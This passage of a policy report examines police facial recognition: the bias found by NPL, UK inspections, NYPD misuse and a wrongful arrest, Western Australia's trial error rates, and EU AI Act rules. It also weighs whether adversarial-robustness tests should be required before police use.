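NPL's test did uncover a serious problem, bias in the algorithm, and the government asked the police inspectorate to investigate how forces used the algorithm. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

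Police forces elsewhere rely on the same laboratories. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* cites both NIST and NPL when answering a question about accuracy testing. The force's software comes from NEC, the only vendor known to have submitted a live system to NPL, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The main text of Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists risks such as false alerts, unauthorised access and keeping data too long, but not adversarial images.

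That omission matters little for a live camera, because passers-by cannot edit the pixels it records. It would matter if the force later used the same algorithm to search pictures from social media, because neither laboratory's results would show how easily a suspect could defeat the search.

### What inspectors found in the UK

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published its inspection of retrospective searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that UK police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports 3,360 searches of the national database in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021.

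A possible match may be the wrong person, so the 74% is not an accuracy rate. If software returns a list of 20 different people, at least 19 of them are not the person in the picture.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence rather than evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The algorithm also wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often than others.

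A more robust recogniser would not correct an officer's belief that a match is proof, and it might not help much with blurred pictures either.

The ICO also found weaknesses when it audited five forces, with poorer compliance with data protection law in retrospective searches than in live use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. A pixel-budget test is also most relevant to retrospective searches, because some of the images come from people outside the police.

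### Wrongful arrests and the New York review

New York City's Department of Investigation published a review of the NYPD's use of face recognition on 17 November 2026 and made 17 recommendations. The NYPD's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which draws on local news reports. NYPD investigators also broke department policy by using photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for the person they were looking for.

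When police search with a celebrity's photograph in place of the suspect's, the recogniser returns people who resemble the celebrity. It would do so even if it withstood every pixel-level attack.

NYPD policy treats a match as a lead, not as probable cause for arrest, but this has not prevented wrongful arrests. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes how police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search in a public lewdness investigation. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and has said that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody. Prosecutors continued the case after his lawyers offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene, but it was later dismissed.

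The Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams, knows of seven wrongful arrests over five years in New York that involved face recognition. The true number may be higher because the group counts only cases it has seen, so dividing seven by the number of searches would not give a reliable rate of wrongful arrest.

Large galleries make false matches more likely, because a search returns the strangers who most resemble the probe. If detectives then put one of them in a photo line-up, a witness may choose that person because of the same resemblance. The witness's choice is weak support for the match, since both can be wrong for the same reason. Phone location records or a large difference in height are a more independent check.

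### The Western Australia trial

Western Australia's police ran live cameras from June to October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports an earlier count of 905,117 faces and eight wrong alerts. Police linked those eight to darker skin tones, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs.

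Western Australia's police force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This rate describes the risk to a passer-by. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) divides the same nine by the 292 alerts and gets about 3.1%, which is how often an officer can expect an alert to be wrong. With so few alerts, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.8%.

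Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, proposed a third measure in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). He would count how many of the 122 people arrested are not convicted. That count would help judge the arrests but not the recogniser, because a court can acquit someone whom the software identified correctly. Police say they arrested nobody on a false alert, although each false alert led officers to question the person.

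None of these measures shows how many wanted people the system missed. The trial produced 283 correct alerts. If 300 people on the watchlist passed the cameras, the system missed 17 of them (6%), and if 600 passed, it missed 317 (53%). The police would have published the same figures in both cases. To measure misses, a force can put volunteers on a test watchlist and have them walk past the cameras, with and without disguises.

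The false alert result from a smaller UK trial also doesn't measure how many people evaded the cameras. Live cameras at the port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces and gave no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. If the faces count as independent trials, this result puts the false alert rate below about 0.04%, within the target of 0.1%.

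### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. These systems identify people by comparing them with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. They include live watchlist cameras and many retrospective searches. The Act excludes one-to-one verification from this category if its only purpose is to confirm a claimed identity, such as checking that a traveller matches a passport. Other laws, including data protection law, still apply to verification.

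The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers adversarial examples. But the Act does not specify a norm, a value of ε or a maximum attack success rate, so two vendors' results may not be comparable.

The Act also limits what the police may do with a system:

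- Police may not use real-time identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first.
- A retrospective search for a suspect or convicted person needs approval beforehand or within 48 hours. There is an exception for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime.
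- Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a retrospective search result alone.
- Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate for police work.

The ban on real-time identification, with its exceptions, has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's high-risk duties, including those on robustness, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as police identification, so a force should check the amended text to see which date applies.

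The Act does not govern police in the UK, New York or Western Australia. HMICFRS found that the UK has no comprehensive law on police face recognition. A week before HMICFRS published its inspection report, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Whether robustness tests should be a condition of use

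Supporters of a compulsory robustness test can point out that ordinary evaluations do not detect weakness to adversarial perturbations. If someone publishes a tool that alters photographs, a suspect needs no special skill to use it, and one successful method could spread quickly. The test is also cheap compared with a street trial. An attack designed to frame someone would be rare but could do that person great harm.

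A pass mark could, however, make a police system worse. Suppose a defence cuts the share of altered probes that evade a match from 60% to 20%, but raises the miss rate on unaltered probes from 5% to 6%. In the example with 10,000 searches and 1% of probes altered, the force would save 40 leads and lose 99. The defence would save more leads than it lost only if more than about 2.4% of probes were altered. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained recognisers lost far more than one percentage point of accuracy on clean pairs, although newer methods may lose less.

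Other critics think the important questions are not technical. Bot Mutiny quotes Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on face recognition, who stresses that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal requirement. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police face recognition is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. On this view, a recogniser that resists dodging is worse because it leaves people fewer ways to avoid being tracked.

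Passing a robustness test does not make police use of face recognition lawful, because courts have also judged that use on grounds other than accuracy under attack. In 2020 the UK's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken privacy, data protection and equality laws by using face recognition, as Liberty Investigates reports.

The evidence from 2026 supports putting human review and legal limits first. The failures in the UK and New York involved unchecked results, poor probes and missing supervision, all of which can happen with unaltered images. A force that searches pictures from suspects or the public should still commission a robustness test before it relies on the results. It should publish the curve over several perturbation budgets alongside the ordinary error rates, rather than set a single pass mark, which might favor a less accurate system. For a system used only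 with live police cameras, a test with volunteers and disguises is a better use of the money.

### Decisions a bounded test can support

For police searches, the test should use the force's own front end, a gallery of realistic size and a candidate list as long as the one operators see. It should count how often the right photograph drops off the list and, separately, how often an altered picture brings up a chosen innocent person. It should report results separately for each demographic group.

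| Decision | Can a bounded test help? |
|---|---|
| Which of two recognisers to use for pictures from social media | Yes, if both face equally strong attacks and their ordinary error rates are also compared. |
| Whether to require the original file and a record of its source | Yes. A high success rate at small budgets is a reason to check where a picture came from. |
| How many candidates to show an operator | Partly. A longer list makes dodging harder but shows more innocent people. |
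| Whether an empty result rules a suspect out | Only as a warning. A high dodging rate is one more reason not to treat an empty result as proof. |
| Whether to put live cameras in a street | No. The decision depends on the law, the likely benefit, false alerts and tests with real people. |
| Whether to arrest someone | No. Officers need independent evidence about that person. |
| How many wrongful arrests to expect | No. The number depends on how often searches return strangers and on what officers do next. |
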